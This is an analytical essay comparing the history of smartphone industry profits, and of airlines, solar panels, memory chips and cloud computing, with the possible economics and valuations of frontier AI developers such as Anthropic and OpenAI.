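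### The leaders of 2007

When Apple began selling the iPhone in 2007, Nokia of Finland made about half of the world's smartphones. BlackBerry, a Canadian company whose phones gave office workers secure email, had about a fifth of the market by 2009. Both wrote their own operating systems. The first Android phone went on sale in 2008, and manufacturers such as Samsung, HTC, LG and Motorola adopted Android. Xiaomi, Huawei, OPPO and vivo followed in the early 2010s with much cheaper Android phones.

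Apps largely decided the contest between smartphone operating systems. Developers wrote for the systems with the most paying users, and buyers chose phones that had the apps they wanted. Nokia gave up its own system in 2011 and agreed in 2013 to sell its phone business to Microsoft for about $7 billion. Microsoft wrote off more than that amount in 2015.

BlackBerry's revenue rose from about $3 billion in the year before the iPhone, the product that would ruin it, to nearly $20 billion four years later. Company IT departments had built their email systems around BlackBerry phones and seemed unlikely to switch. Then employees began bringing their own iPhones to work, and three years after the peak BlackBerry's revenue was under $7 billion. Fast growth and business customers who looked settled did not protect BlackBerry, and they are also Anthropic's main evidence of customer loyalty.

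LG left the phone business in 2021 after losing about $4.5 billion over nearly six years. A Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Malaysia in 2023 attributes the disappearance of Nokia, BlackBerry, Palm and HTC to thin margins. That explanation fits HTC and LG, whose Android phones were much like everyone else's. It fits Nokia and BlackBerry less well, since both earned good margins until customers left for better software.

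### Who earned the profit

In 2022 Apple sold 18% of the world's smartphones, took 48% of the revenue and made 85% of the operating profit, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research (2023). Samsung made another 12% of the profit, leaving about 3% for all other manufacturers. Apple's share of the profit had been similar in 2015 (Fortune, 2015) and in 2016, when *Apple's iPhone Has Set a New Profit Record* (Reisinger, 2016) put Apple's profit at $8.5 billion out of $9.4 billion for the industry. Its share was lower in the spring of 2018, at 62%, and more than 600 of the smaller brands together earned less than 1% that quarter, according to *With 12% market share, Apple took 62% of global cellphone profits* (Peters, 2018).

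| Period | Apple's share of phones sold | Apple's share of operating profit | Samsung's share of operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter of 2015 | under 20% | 92% | — |
| July to September 2016 | — | 91% | — |
| April to June 2018 | 12% | 62% | 17% |
| Full year 2022 | 18% | 85% | 12% |

Analysts have to estimate the profit shares because Apple publishes the iPhone's revenue but not its operating profit, Samsung reports phones together with network equipment, and OPPO and vivo are private. For Apple, they have to decide how much of its spending on research, advertising and staff belongs to the iPhone. The shares also depend on how analysts count losses. If Apple earns $90, Samsung earns $20 and the other makers together lose $10, Apple has 90% of the industry's $100 net profit but 82% of the $110 that the profitable makers earned. The 2015 figure covers only the eight largest makers.

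Even revenue shares are uncertain. For the first quarter of 2026, TechInsights' *Value Share* (2026) gives Apple 53% of smartphone revenue, while Counterpoint's estimate, reported in 9to5Mac's *iPhone 17 demand helped Apple hit record Q1 smartphone revenue*, is 48%. A difference of five or ten points between profit estimates therefore means little.

Apple's lead in phones sold is much smaller. IDC (2026), another research firm, estimates that Apple shipped 248 million phones in 2025, or 19.7% of the total, against 19.1% for Samsung and 13.1% for Xiaomi. DW (2026) reports that, on Counterpoint's figures, Samsung had sold the most phones for 14 years until 2025. Apple earned far more than Samsung during nearly all of that time.

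Apple's share of smartphone profit appears to be higher now than in 2022, based on recent company accounts. iPhone revenue was $57.6 billion from July to September 2026 (Jonny Evans, *Apple Q4 financials*, 2026). Apple's overall operating margin was 31%, but services such as the App Store have higher margins than devices, so 25% is a cautious guess for the iPhone, which would give a profit of about $14 billion. Samsung's phone and network business lost about $0.4 billion in the same quarter. The remaining makers would have needed a combined operating profit of roughly $3 billion, or about 8% of their sales, to bring Apple's share below 85%. Few of them are likely to have earned that margin in a quarter of falling sales and rising costs.

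### Margins at Apple, Samsung and Xiaomi

Apple (2026) reported a gross margin of 47.9% for the quarter, about one point of which came from tariff refunds. That figure includes services. If services have a gross margin of about 75%, as they did in Apple's previous full year, the devices' margin can be worked out:

1. Apple's gross profit was 47.9% of $114.5 billion, or $54.8 billion.
2. Services brought in $31.6 billion and about $23.7 billion of gross profit.
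3. Devices therefore earned about $31.1 billion on $82.9 billion of sales, a margin of 38%.

In the second quarter of 2026, the smartphone industry's gross margin was 26% (Ma, 2026, *Global Smartphone Gross Profit Tracker by Brand, Q2 2026*), and Apple had 49% of the revenue (Counterpoint Research, 2026). If iPhones earned the same 38% margin, all the other makers together earned about 15%. Xiaomi reported a gross margin on phones of 12.6% in 2024, which is consistent with this estimate.

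| Business | Period | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, whole company | July to September 2026 | 47.9% | 31% |
| Apple, devices only | July to September 2026 | about 38% | — |
| Samsung, phones and networks | July to September 2025 | — | 11% |
| Samsung, phones and networks | July to September 2026 | — | −2% |
| Xiaomi, phones only | 2024 | 12.6% | — |
| All makers except Apple | April to June 2026 | about 15% | — |

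Apple's operating margin comes from *How Does Apple (AAPL) Make Money?* (Who Reports Today, 2026), and Samsung's 2025 margin comes from the accounts in *Samsung Mobile Unit Reports Strong Q3 Gains* (ICTbusiness).

Samsung's phone business went from a healthy profit to a loss in a year because memory chips became scarce. AI data centres use a lot of memory, and IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) estimates that phone makers' memory costs rose about 350% in a year. Money Today's *Even with strong Galaxy S26 sales* (2026) reports that Samsung's phone and network business made its first ever quarterly loss in the second quarter, even though its revenue grew 13.7%.

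Sellers with thin margins could not absorb the extra cost. OPPO's phones sold for an average of $254 in the third quarter of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research (2025). At a 15% margin, OPPO would earn $38 on each, so a $40 rise in the cost of parts would wipe out its gross profit. The average iPhone sells for roughly $1,000 and earns Apple about $380, so the same increase would take about a tenth of that. Apple kept its prices largely stable through the spring while Android makers raised theirs, and it gained customers. By the third quarter, Apple's shipments were flat on a year earlier, while Samsung's had fallen 5%, Xiaomi's 29% and OPPO's 39%, according to Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*.

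### How Apple avoided the Android makers' fate

Android phones became close to a commodity because their makers got the important parts from the same suppliers. Google supplied the operating system, Qualcomm or MediaTek supplied the processor, and contract factories could assemble the phone. A new company could enter the market with little research of its own, and when a supplier improved a part, rival phone makers soon had it too. Manufacturers still competed on cameras, screens and design, but a buyer who disliked one Android phone could switch to another next time and lose almost nothing.

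Apple's operating system runs only on Apple's devices, so no rival can sell a cheaper phone that runs it. Developers write apps for the iPhone because its owners spend a lot, and Apple takes 15% to 30% of most digital sales in its App Store. An owner who switches to another brand gives up every app they have bought. Apple also designs its own processors and sells only a few models, so it can spread the cost of each design over tens of millions of phones. Its brand also supports the price, though it is hard to measure by how much.

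Nearly all of Apple's smartphone sales are at the expensive end. Counterpoint estimates that phones with a wholesale price of at least $600 made up 29% of all smartphone sales in the first half of 2026, and that Apple sold 65% of these and Samsung 19% (KNTS, *Apple takes 65% of premium smartphone sales*). Apple's premium phones were therefore about 19% of all smartphones sold, close to its share of the whole market.

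Samsung's record suggests that making components, advertising heavily and selling expensive phones were not enough to earn high margins. Samsung makes its own memory, screens and some processors, but its operating margin was only about 11% in a good quarter. It also tried to build its own operating systems, Bada and Tizen, but few developers wrote phone apps for them. In 2014 Samsung still earned 35% of its and Apple's combined smartphone profit. Many of its best customers left when Apple released larger iPhones that autumn, and by the next year Apple had 92% of the combined profit of the eight largest makers.

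Owning an operating system was not enough either, since Nokia, BlackBerry and Palm each had one. Apple's lasting advantage was the many products outside developers had built that worked only on its system.

### The profit that went to other layers

Google earned well from Android without charging for it, because phone owners searched with Google and bought apps in its store. During a lawsuit in 2016, a lawyer for the software company Oracle said that Android had brought Google $22 billion of profit since 2008, a figure Google tried to keep out of the public record. To reach Apple's customers too, Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine on its devices, according to court papers in the US government's antitrust case. Apple received this money for controlling access to its users, and that year's payment was more than twice what the entire smartphone industry had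 earned in the third quarter of 2016.

Xiaomi followed Google's approach on a smaller scale. It sold phones at low margins, but its gross margin on the phones' advertising and other internet services was about 77% in 2024.

Some component suppliers did well too. Qualcomm designs processors and modems and owns patents that almost every phone maker has to license. About 70% of its licensing revenue is pre-tax profit. TSMC is the only company that can manufacture the most advanced chips at scale, yet Benedict Evans notes that its net income last year was $53 billion, less than half of Apple's.

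Samsung makes phones and supplies chips, so its accounts show how profit can move between layers. In the third quarter of 2025, its phone and network business made ₩3.6 trillion of the ₩12.2 trillion operating profit that Samsung (2025) reported. A year later that business lost ₩0.6 trillion and the chip business made ₩106.5 trillion, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *삼성전자 DX, 두 분기 연속 적자…스마트폰 6천억원·가전 2천억원 손실*. The change shows how quickly suppliers of a scarce component can take margin from everyone who has to buy it. It does not show that chipmakers normally take the phone industry's profit, because most of the gain came from buyers of AI hardware and very little from phones.

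### An AI developer as an Android phone maker

If AI developers resemble Android makers, they will sell similar products and keep 15% of revenue or less before paying for research, and many will leave the market. Sceptics mostly expect this outcome. Dubach (2025) argues in *Is AI Really Eating the World?* that dozens of models perform about equally well and that the money comes from fitting them into businesses. His example is the consulting firm Accenture, which expected $3 billion of generative AI bookings in its 2025 financial year.

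Some facts support him. Open-weight models are only months behind, the leading developer has changed several times, and at least half of the businesses that pay for AI in Ramp's data pay both OpenAI and Anthropic. But Anthropic recorded $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, nearly six times Accenture's figure for a whole year, so his claim that the revenue was not coming from the models now looks wrong.

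Unlike Android makers, frontier developers also do much of the difficult work themselves. Android makers earned little largely because Google and the chipmakers had done that work for phones and supplied it to everyone. Companies that host open-weight models for a fee are the most like Android makers, since they all sell nearly the same product. Open-weight developers are closer to Google, since many give away the model and hope to earn money elsewhere. Free software pushed phone makers' margins down, and free models could do the same to Anthropic's and OpenAI's if customers come to accept them as substitutes.

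This would be the worst of the three possibilities for shareholders. At a 10% margin after tax, which would have been good for Samsung's phones, a $2 trillion company needs about $3.6 trillion of yearly revenue to justify its valuation.

### An AI developer as Apple

If one AI developer becomes the Apple of its industry, it may serve a minority of users, charge them more and take most of the profit while cheaper products sell far more widely. Anthropic comes closest to this, since it charges more than most of its rivals, earns much of its money from a small group of heavy users and sells them its own tool, Claude Code. Apple's net margin was about 28% last year, close to the 30% that Damodaran assumed for Anthropic, so a company with cheap competitors can earn roughly the margin needed to justify Anthropic's valuation.

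Anthropic lacks Apple's hold on its customers, though. Few people carry two phones, but many businesses pay two AI developers and can shift work between them in a day. Apple's customers also have years of purchases that work only on Apple's system, whereas a business that moves from Claude to ChatGPT keeps its documents and code, even if some instructions and stored memory don't transfer.

If AI became a market like smartphones, one company would also take most of the profit. In 2022, Apple earned 85% of smartphone profits, the second company 12% and everyone else 3%. On Damodaran's August figures, the whole AI industry would earn $1 trillion a year at maturity and be worth $5 trillion today. If AI profits eventually divided as smartphone profits did, the leader would be worth $4.25 trillion today, the runner-up $600 billion and all the others combined $150 billion.

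If only the leader were worth anything, Anthropic's price of $2.2 trillion would imply a 52% chance of becoming the leader, and OpenAI's asking price of $1.25 trillion would imply a 29% chance. That leaves 19% for Google, Meta, SpaceX and every Chinese developer combined. If second place were also worth something, and whenever Anthropic or OpenAI led the other was sure to come second, their combined chance of leading would still have to be about 71%. Those odds look high for two companies that swapped places this year and that compete with Google. The required odds would be lower if the industry's profit were larger.

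### An AI developer as a component supplier

Many people use AI models inside other companies' products, as they use Qualcomm's processors inside phones. A programmer working in Cursor may not care which developer's model it uses. If this becomes the normal way to buy AI, a developer's profits will depend on how hard its models are to replace. A developer that nobody can match would resemble TSMC, with good margins but profits that are small compared with its customers'. Several developers with similar models would be more like memory-chip makers, which earn enormous profits in a shortage and very little in a glut.

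The current shortage of computing power makes the comparison with memory chips uncomfortable for investors. Samsung's chip business made ₩7 trillion in the third quarter of 2025 and fifteen times that a year later. It would be a mistake to value the business as if the latest quarter were normal, and the same caution applies to an AI developer whose prices are high partly because there are too few chips to serve everyone.

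Successful customers also learn to replace their suppliers. Apple replaced other companies' processors with its own and began replacing Qualcomm's modems in 2025. Cursor has similarly built its own model on an open-weight one. AI models are easier to replace than phone chips, because an application can switch models at any time, while a manufacturer designs a phone around a particular processor and keeps buying that processor for as long as it sells the phone.

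All three comparisons can be partly right for the same company. Claude Code gives Anthropic a direct relationship with programmers, as Apple has with phone owners. Anthropic is also a component supplier, because it sells to companies that build their own products. In simple work such as summarising text, it competes with models that are nearly free. Its value depends on how its sales are split among these businesses in ten years.

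### Where the two industries differ

| Feature | Smartphones | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of serving one more customer | About 85% of the price at Android makers, about 62% at Apple | About 15% of revenue at Anthropic, by Tunguz's estimate |
| Pace of improvement | Fast until the mid-2010s, slower since | Models released in the past six months earn most of the revenue |
| When cheap products became good enough | Mid-2010s for most buyers | Already for routine work, not yet for the hardest programming |
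| Cost of a new generation | Modest for an Android maker, which buys the operating system and chips from others | Very high, with training costs growing about 2.4-fold a year |
| Ease of copying | Easy for hardware, but nobody else can sell Apple's operating system | Open-weight models follow in three to ten months |
| Hold on the customer | Strong at Apple, weak at Android makers | Weak for a bare model, untested for developers' own tools |
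| Dependence on suppliers | A few chipmakers, one of which also sells phones | A few chipmakers and cloud companies, several of which also sell models |

AI prices could fall much further than phone prices because serving an AI customer costs so little. An Android maker with a 15% gross margin can cut its price by at most 15% before it loses money on every phone. Anthropic could cut its prices by as much as 85% and still cover the cost of the computing used to answer requests, so a price war would hurt it far more than Xiaomi.

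But a frontier developer could not survive on thin margins for long, because it would have no money left to train the next model. Hundreds of phone brands could survive on very little profit because each spent so little on research. AI developers with such thin margins would have to drop out until the survivors could pay for training again, as in the entry model from economic theory. Frontier AI is therefore unlikely to end up with many barely profitable developers. The sceptics' case is more plausible if it predicts a few sellers that only just cover their costs.

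Fewer companies develop language models than sold smartphones in 2018. More than 600 small phone brands were on sale that year, whereas the OECD counted 47 language model developers in April 2026, few of them at the frontier. Dubach himself put the cost of building a frontier model at $500 million and thought only a few dozen organisations could pay it.

Cheap phones became good enough for most people about ten years ago, but the premium for expensive phones survived. Sales of phones at $600 or more grew by 5% in the first half of 2026, and their share of the market reached a record. Their share rose partly because sales of cheap phones collapsed as memory prices increased, but the number of premium phones sold also grew. So a premium can survive even when cheap alternatives can do nearly everything.

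Apple's success is less reassuring for AI developers than it seems. Apple kept its premium after phones stopped improving quickly because people also buy iPhones out of habit, for their looks and because their families have them. Businesses buy most of the expensive AI, and many told their staff to use cheaper models when bills rose in the summer of 2026. A developer whose only advantage is the best model would lose its premium when improvement slowed.

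Anthropic also depends more on its suppliers than Apple does. Apple had $136 billion of free cash flow in its 2026 financial year, more than Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon combined, according to an analyst quoted by Jonny Evans. It can pay for scarce parts without raising prices. Anthropic fared more like Samsung's phone business. During the shortage of computing, it went from a profit in the second quarter to a loss in the third, though a large donation charge also contributed and its revenue was growing much faster than any phone maker's. Anthropic's position is also more delicate because Google and SpaceX both supply its computing and compete with it.

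### How far the comparison goes

Smartphone makers sold 1.26 billion phones in 2025, but most of them earned little. A huge market doesn't necessarily enrich the companies that serve it, so market size alone can't justify an AI company's valuation. Cheap competitors don't necessarily destroy an expensive product's margin either, since Apple has sold expensive phones alongside cheap ones for 19 years. Google and several suppliers also earned well while most phone makers struggled, so other companies could profit from AI even if its developers earn little.

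The history of smartphones doesn't give the odds that Anthropic or OpenAI will be a durable winner. Benedict Evans argues that analogies have no predictive value. He recalls that many clever people expected Android to beat the iPhone because it was open to every manufacturer, as Microsoft's Windows had been when it beat Apple's Mac in the 1990s. Android did go on to run most of the world's phones, but the comparison with Windows was wrong about profit, because the iPhone kept its developers and its richest customers.

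Nobody could have picked the winner from the industry's early record either. Apple, which later earned most of the profit, had not yet sold a phone in 2006. An AI company that starts next year could also come to earn most of its industry's profit, though it would need far more money than most of the companies that entered the phone business. Apple's 85% share is also a poor guide to how AI profits will divide, because it depended on decisions that companies might have made differently, such as Google's choice to give Android away and Nokia's choice to reject it.

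The smartphone history suggests what to watch in AI. Apple's position became hard to attack once other companies had built many products that worked only on its system. OpenAI tried something similar with its store for custom chatbots and failed. Most software that uses AI can still switch between AI developers' models, and Cursor's customers can keep the tool when the model inside it changes. If software companies began to build products that worked only with Claude or only with ChatGPT, and customers refused to give them up, the comparison with Apple would be much stronger.

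## What happened in other technology industries?

An argument based on smartphones depends on the choice of example, and other industries often lead to different conclusions. Writers on AI also compare it with airlines, solar panels, memory chips, personal computers, internet search and cloud computing. These six are not a random sample either, because people tend to mention an industry when its history supports their case, but they include both good and bad outcomes.

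### Sellers and returns in six industries

Return on capital is a company's yearly profit as a share of the money invested in it. A company earns an excess return only if that return is higher than its cost of capital, the return its investors require, which is usually 8% to 10% a year for a large business.

| Industry | Sellers | Return on capital | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Several hundred | About 6%, all airlines | 2012–19, average |
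| Solar panels | Dozens | LONGi: about 24%, then about −14% | 2022 and 2024 |
| Memory chips | Three, with about 95% of the main type | Micron: about 12%, ranging from −13% to 44% | Fiscal 2018–25, average |
| Personal computers | Dozens | Compaq 5%, Dell 39% | 2000 |
| PC software and processors | One dominant company in each | Microsoft 23%, Intel 28% | 2000 |
| Search | One, with about 90% | Alphabet 31% | 2024 |
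| Cloud computing | Three, with about 63% | Amazon's cloud business: 26% before tax | 2024 |

The airline figure comes from *Understanding the Pandemic's impact on the Aviation Value Chain*, by IATA, the airlines' trade association. The company figures are net profit divided by shareholders' equity, from the annual accounts, except Amazon's, which is its cloud business's operating profit divided by that business's assets. Some figures cover only one year, 2000 was near the top of a boom, and Alphabet's figure includes everything it owns. So the table is precise enough to separate good industries from bad ones, but not to rank the good ones.

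Airlines made operating profits every year from 2012 to 2019, but their returns fell short of what investors required by an average of $17.9 billion a year, according to IATA (2022). Airports earned $4.6 billion a year more than their investors required. IATA campaigns against high airport charges, so it has a reason to publicise the contrast. CAPA's *Aviation value chain*, which draws on the same work by the consulting firm McKinsey, reports that airlines' returns nearly doubled between 1999–2009 and 2010–18 but remained the lowest in aviation.

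Boeing and Airbus will sell the same aircraft to any airline, and passengers compare fares online. An extra passenger on a scheduled flight costs almost nothing, so airlines with empty seats cut their fares. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* quotes David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia, who expects AI computing prices to fall in the same way unless the industry becomes a monopoly or an oligopoly. But many air routes have only two or three airlines, so an oligopoly may not be enough to prevent price cuts. Having fewer competitors probably helped airlines in the United States, where mergers left four of them with most domestic passengers. CAPA found that only North American and European airlines earned more than their cost of capital.

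McKinsey's *Which aviation subsectors are flying high and which face turbulence* estimates that aviation as a whole, from aircraft makers to airports, fell about $14 billion short of its cost of capital in 2024. Suppliers therefore did not collect everything that airlines failed to earn, and passengers must have received part of it as low fares. If AI developers earn little, their customers could similarly gain more than suppliers such as Nvidia or Amazon.

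Makers of personal computers bought Windows from Microsoft and most of their processors from Intel. In 2000 Microsoft kept 41% of its revenue as net profit and Intel 31%, compared with 7% at Dell and 1% at Compaq, then the largest PC maker. Dell still earned an excellent return on the little capital it needed, because customers paid for their computers weeks before Dell paid its suppliers. A frontier AI company can't copy this because it has to pay for chips and training long before customers pay for the model.

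Google has earned lasting profits from search even though its users can easily switch. Microsoft's Bing is free and takes a second to try, but Google has handled about 90% of the world's searches for well over a decade. Habit helps Google keep its users, as do its record of what people click on and the billions of dollars it pays to be the default search engine on phones. In 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, partly through those payments. ChatGPT is the AI product most like Google, since many people open it out of habit, but OpenAI still earns little from advertising.

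### Solar panels: right about the technology, wrong about the shares

Around 2010 investors expected solar power to become one of the world's main sources of electricity, and they were right. *如果AI最危险的地方，在于它太便宜了呢？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, describes how solar manufacturers fared. Chinese local governments gave them land, loans and tax relief. Anyone could buy a production line, so the early leaders soon lost their technical advantage. Panel prices fell 40% in 2011 alone, and some leading makers' gross margins dropped below minus 60%.

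The world installed about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2010, at roughly $2 a watt, and about 600 gigawatts in 2024, at roughly $0.10 a watt. Annual installations rose about 35-fold, but annual spending on panels rose only from about $34 billion to about $60 billion, and dozens of manufacturers had built factories to compete for that money.

Q-Cells of Germany, the largest maker of solar cells in 2008, filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Suntech of China became the largest panel maker, but its shares fell from over $80 at the end of 2007 to under $1 in 2013. Suntech had signed a ten-year contract for silicon wafers during a shortage in 2006, and paid about $120 million to get out of it when prices collapsed. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed much larger long-term contracts for computing during a shortage, and would have the same problem if computing became cheap.

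An investor who foresaw all of this in 2010, including China's dominance, and bought shares in solar panel makers would still have lost most of their money. The Huxiu commentary says that the owners of solar power stations and the people who used the electricity gained instead.

A few solar panel makers did well for a time. LONGi, one of the largest in China, earned ¥14.8 billion in 2022, then lost ¥8.6 billion in 2024 after the industry had again built too many factories. First Solar, an American company with its own type of panel, made a net profit of about 31% of revenue in 2024. But tariffs kept out its Chinese competitors, and tax credits for American manufacturing supplied about $1 billion of its $1.3 billion profit.

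The commentary predicts that AI will repeat this history. In May 2026 DeepSeek made a 75% discount permanent, cutting its price to about $1 per million output tokens, compared with $25 to $30 for leading Western models. On a public programming test, DeepSeek's model scored 80.6 and the best Western model 80.8. These scores are weak evidence of equal quality, because open-weight models do relatively better on public tests than on private ones. Models are also harder to compare than solar panels, because price per watt covers almost everything that matters to a panel buyer, while no single number measures how well a model reviews a contract.

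The commentary's argument about agents is better. An agent may use millions of tokens to book one trip, so people will use agents widely only if tokens are very cheap. Spending on tokens then rises only if usage grows faster than prices fall. In solar, usage grew only slightly faster than prices fell. Anthropic's customers have so far increased their usage much faster than the cost of a task has fallen.

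### Memory chips: three sellers and a violent cycle

The history of memory chips helps show whether having only a few sellers is enough to secure steady profits. In the mid-1990s, about 20 companies made DRAM, the main type of memory in computers and phones. Many left after price crashes. Germany's Qimonda failed in 2009, and Japan's Elpida failed in 2012 and was bought by the American company Micron. That left Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron with about 95% of the market, and a newcomer would have needed tens of billions of dollars and years of practice to catch up.

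Memory-chip makers' profits remained unsteady. Micron earned $14.1 billion in its 2018 financial year, lost $5.8 billion in 2023 and earned $8.5 billion in 2025. In 2023 SK Hynix had an operating loss of ₩7.7 trillion and Samsung's chip division lost ₩14.9 trillion.

A memory-chip factory costs more than $10 billion and takes two or three years to build. Chipmakers order new ones when prices are high, so the factories tend to open at about the same time. The three main makers build chips to the same technical standards, so a laptop maker can use any of them. In a slump, each chipmaker keeps its factories running because making one more chip costs little once the factory exists.

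The two-seller example from economic theory, where a unit costs $2 and sells for $5.33 when both sellers are at full capacity, shows how far this can move profits. Suppose that the amount buyers will pay, at most $12 a unit, changes by $3 while both factories stay full:

| Market | Price | Profit per unit, before the cost of the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Slump | $2.33 | $0.33 |
| Normal | $5.33 | $3.33 |
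| Boom | $8.33 | $6.33 |

When demand for memory chips changes by a quarter, profit changes by nine-tenths. Sellers could avoid the slump by cutting output together, but agreeing to do so is illegal in most countries. Samsung pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing memory prices between 1999 and 2002 and paid a $300 million fine. Despite the price-fixing, 2001 was one of the worst years in the industry's history.

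Micron's average return of about 12% over eight years is close to what investors require from such a volatile company. Consolidation therefore improved returns in the memory-chip industry from bad to tolerable, but did not produce large excess returns. The 2026 shortage will raise the average, perhaps by a great deal, since Samsung's chip profits recently rose fifteenfold in a year, but nobody knows how much of that gain the next slump will erase.

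Memory makers have done better when customers could not easily replace their chips. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, a stacked type that Nvidia tests and approves for each new processor. SK Hynix won approval first, and its operating margin in 2024 was 35%, compared with 14% at Samsung's chip division. Samsung has since recovered, so SK Hynix's advantage lasted a few product generations at most.

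### Cloud computing: lower prices and higher margins

Optimists about AI like to compare its developers to cloud providers, which rent out computing and storage in their own data centres. Cloud providers kept cutting prices and stayed profitable. *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, which is otherwise pessimistic about AI developers, counts 134 price cuts since 2006 by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's operating margin was 19% in 2015 and reached a record 39.5% in the first quarter of 2025.

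Costs fell along with prices. Suppose an hour of computing sells for $1 and costs 63 cents to supply. If both fall by 10% a year, the customer pays 41% less after five years and the margin is still 37%. Amazon bought better chips each year and later designed its own, and it spread the cost of its software over more customers. Part of the improvement in margins came from accounting. Amazon raised its estimate of how long a server lasts in steps, from three years in 2019 to six by 2024, which lowered the cost it recorded each year. The last increase alone added about $3 billion to its 2024 operating profit.

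Falling costs explain why Amazon could afford to cut prices. They don't explain why competition failed to push prices down further, as it did in solar, where costs were also falling quickly. In March 2014 it looked as if it would. Google cut its cloud prices sharply, and Amazon and Microsoft followed within days. AWS's operating margin dropped from 23% in the first quarter to 8% in the second, but was back at 17% by the end of the year. The price war did not last, for several reasons:

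- **Customers built on more than rented computers.** They also used Amazon's databases, security controls and other tools. Moving to Google would have meant rewriting software, retraining staff and risking failures.
- **Price cuts affected only part of the bill.** Amazon cut prices mainly on basic computing and storage, which customers compare. Fewer customers compare the price of a specialised database they already depend on.
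- **Few companies could pay for data centres around the world.** Google had the money, but its cloud business still lost $5.6 billion in 2020 and made its first quarterly profit only in 2023.

Cloud providers charged customers to move their data out, roughly $56,000 for a petabyte (a million gigabytes) at Amazon's list prices. In 2024 Amazon, Google and Microsoft dropped the charge for customers who were leaving altogether. The margin at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, continued to rise, so the fee was probably not what kept customers there.

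AI developers' costs are falling quickly too, so cheaper tokens need not mean thin margins. But developers have not yet shown that customers will stay when a rival offers a similar model for less. Much of what makes it hard for a business to switch providers, such as its databases and records, is in the data centres of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell several developers' models to the same customers. These cloud providers could keep their customers whichever model wins. They also earn money from a server for about five years, while a model earns most of its revenue in six months.

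### How often do technology booms end in a bust?

A handful of industries is too small a sample to show how common each outcome is. William Gildea, who writes for the newsletter Exponential View, studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that required physical construction, such as British bicycle making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that three in four of these booms ended in a bust, and that share prices in the busts fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. Exponential View also sells a service for investors in AI.

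AI is clearly one of the booms that require construction. Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and would spend about twice that in 2026. They warn that these companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match. Writing in Fortune, the financial historian Liaquat Ahamed compares the spending with the American railway boom of the 1870s. He puts AI construction, including by independent developers and other startups, at 2% to 3% of American output a year. According to EconoFact, a site where economists explain policy, the railway companies borrowed heavily. When investors stopped buying their bonds, many failed and brought down one of New York's largest banks, and the panic of 1873 followed.

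The three-in-four figure depends on how Gildea chose the booms, and the article doesn't define a boom or a bust. People remember a boom partly because it collapsed. If the study missed 100 booms that didn't collapse, the failure rate would be 150 in 300, or one in two. A fund manager writing in Asia Times similarly complains that histories of bubbles list only the failures, though someone who invests in new technology has an interest in saying so. Gildea's method is less exposed to this problem than most, since the study started from a list of technologies, not crashes. Booms that happened together, such as those of the late 1990s, are also not independent, so the 200 booms provide less evidence than 200 independent ones would.

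Half of the busts involved a fall of more than 58%, which on these figures is about 38% of all construction booms. A 58% fall would take Anthropic's valuation from $2.2 trillion on 3 December to about $920 billion, slightly below the valuation at which private investors bought in May. Someone who bought at a quarter of the peak price would still be 68% ahead after such a fall.

Warren and Gildea think AI shares two features with past busts. Investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and outside money, much of it debt, pays for the construction. But AI already has paying customers, whereas companies in past busts built ahead of demand. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now operating. To cover the data centres companies have promised for the next two years, revenue must grow by 64% a year, which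 implies that the yearly cost will nearly quadruple. Anthropic's revenue is growing much faster than that, but OpenAI's has stopped growing.

The difference should lower the estimated chance of a bust, but nobody has measured by how much. A three in four chance of a bust means odds of three to one. If, for example, revenue had kept pace with construction twice as often in booms that ended well as in those that ended badly, the odds for AI would fall to one and a half to one, a 60% chance of a bust.

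A bust would not tell us whether a few companies will earn high profits in the 2030s. Amazon's shares collapsed after 2000, but it later became one of the most profitable companies in the world. Gildea's rate is therefore mainly evidence about whether today's buyers are paying too much too soon.

### How much of the gain do innovators keep?

*Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), from the American research organisation NBER, summarises its working paper in which the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the benefit of new technology its inventors keep as profit. He used figures for the whole American economy outside farming from 1948 to 2001, rather than choosing cases. Innovators kept about 7% of the gain as excess return in the first year, and that share shrank by 20% a year as rivals copied or improved on the product. Over the whole life of an innovation, they kept about 2.2%.

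Suppose a new technology benefits society by $100 a year for good:

1. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second, $4.48 in the third, and so on.
2. At a discount rate of 9%, those profits are worth $7 / (0.09 + 0.20), or about $24 today.
3. The whole benefit is worth $100 / 0.09, or about $1,111.
4. The innovator's share is $24 out of $1,111, which is 2.2%.

An AI company's advantage seems to shrink faster. If it shrinks at 45% a year, near the middle of the range Zhang and colleagues estimate for AI developers, the innovator's share in the example falls to 1.2%.

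Nordhaus used the model to explain the internet boom. If productivity growth in computing, software and telecommunications had tripled after 1995 and companies had kept 90% of the gains, their value would have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise in the stock market up to 2000. If companies had kept the share that innovators historically kept, their value would have risen by $400 billion. Investors could have been right about the technology and still have overestimated the increase in value 15-fold, because they overestimated how much of the gain companies would keep. Krugman (2025), in *What history can teach us about AI frenzy*, also notes that a technology can transform the economy without producing profits for the businesses at its cutting edge.

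By Damodaran's August figures, the AI industry would need to make about $1 trillion of profit a year in ten years. If it kept 7% of the gains from AI, those gains would have to be about $14 trillion a year, or 8% of world output by then. If it kept 2.2%, they would have to be $45 trillion, or about a quarter of world output. These estimates are somewhat too high, because part of the $1 trillion is an ordinary return on the money invested, which Nordhaus leaves out.

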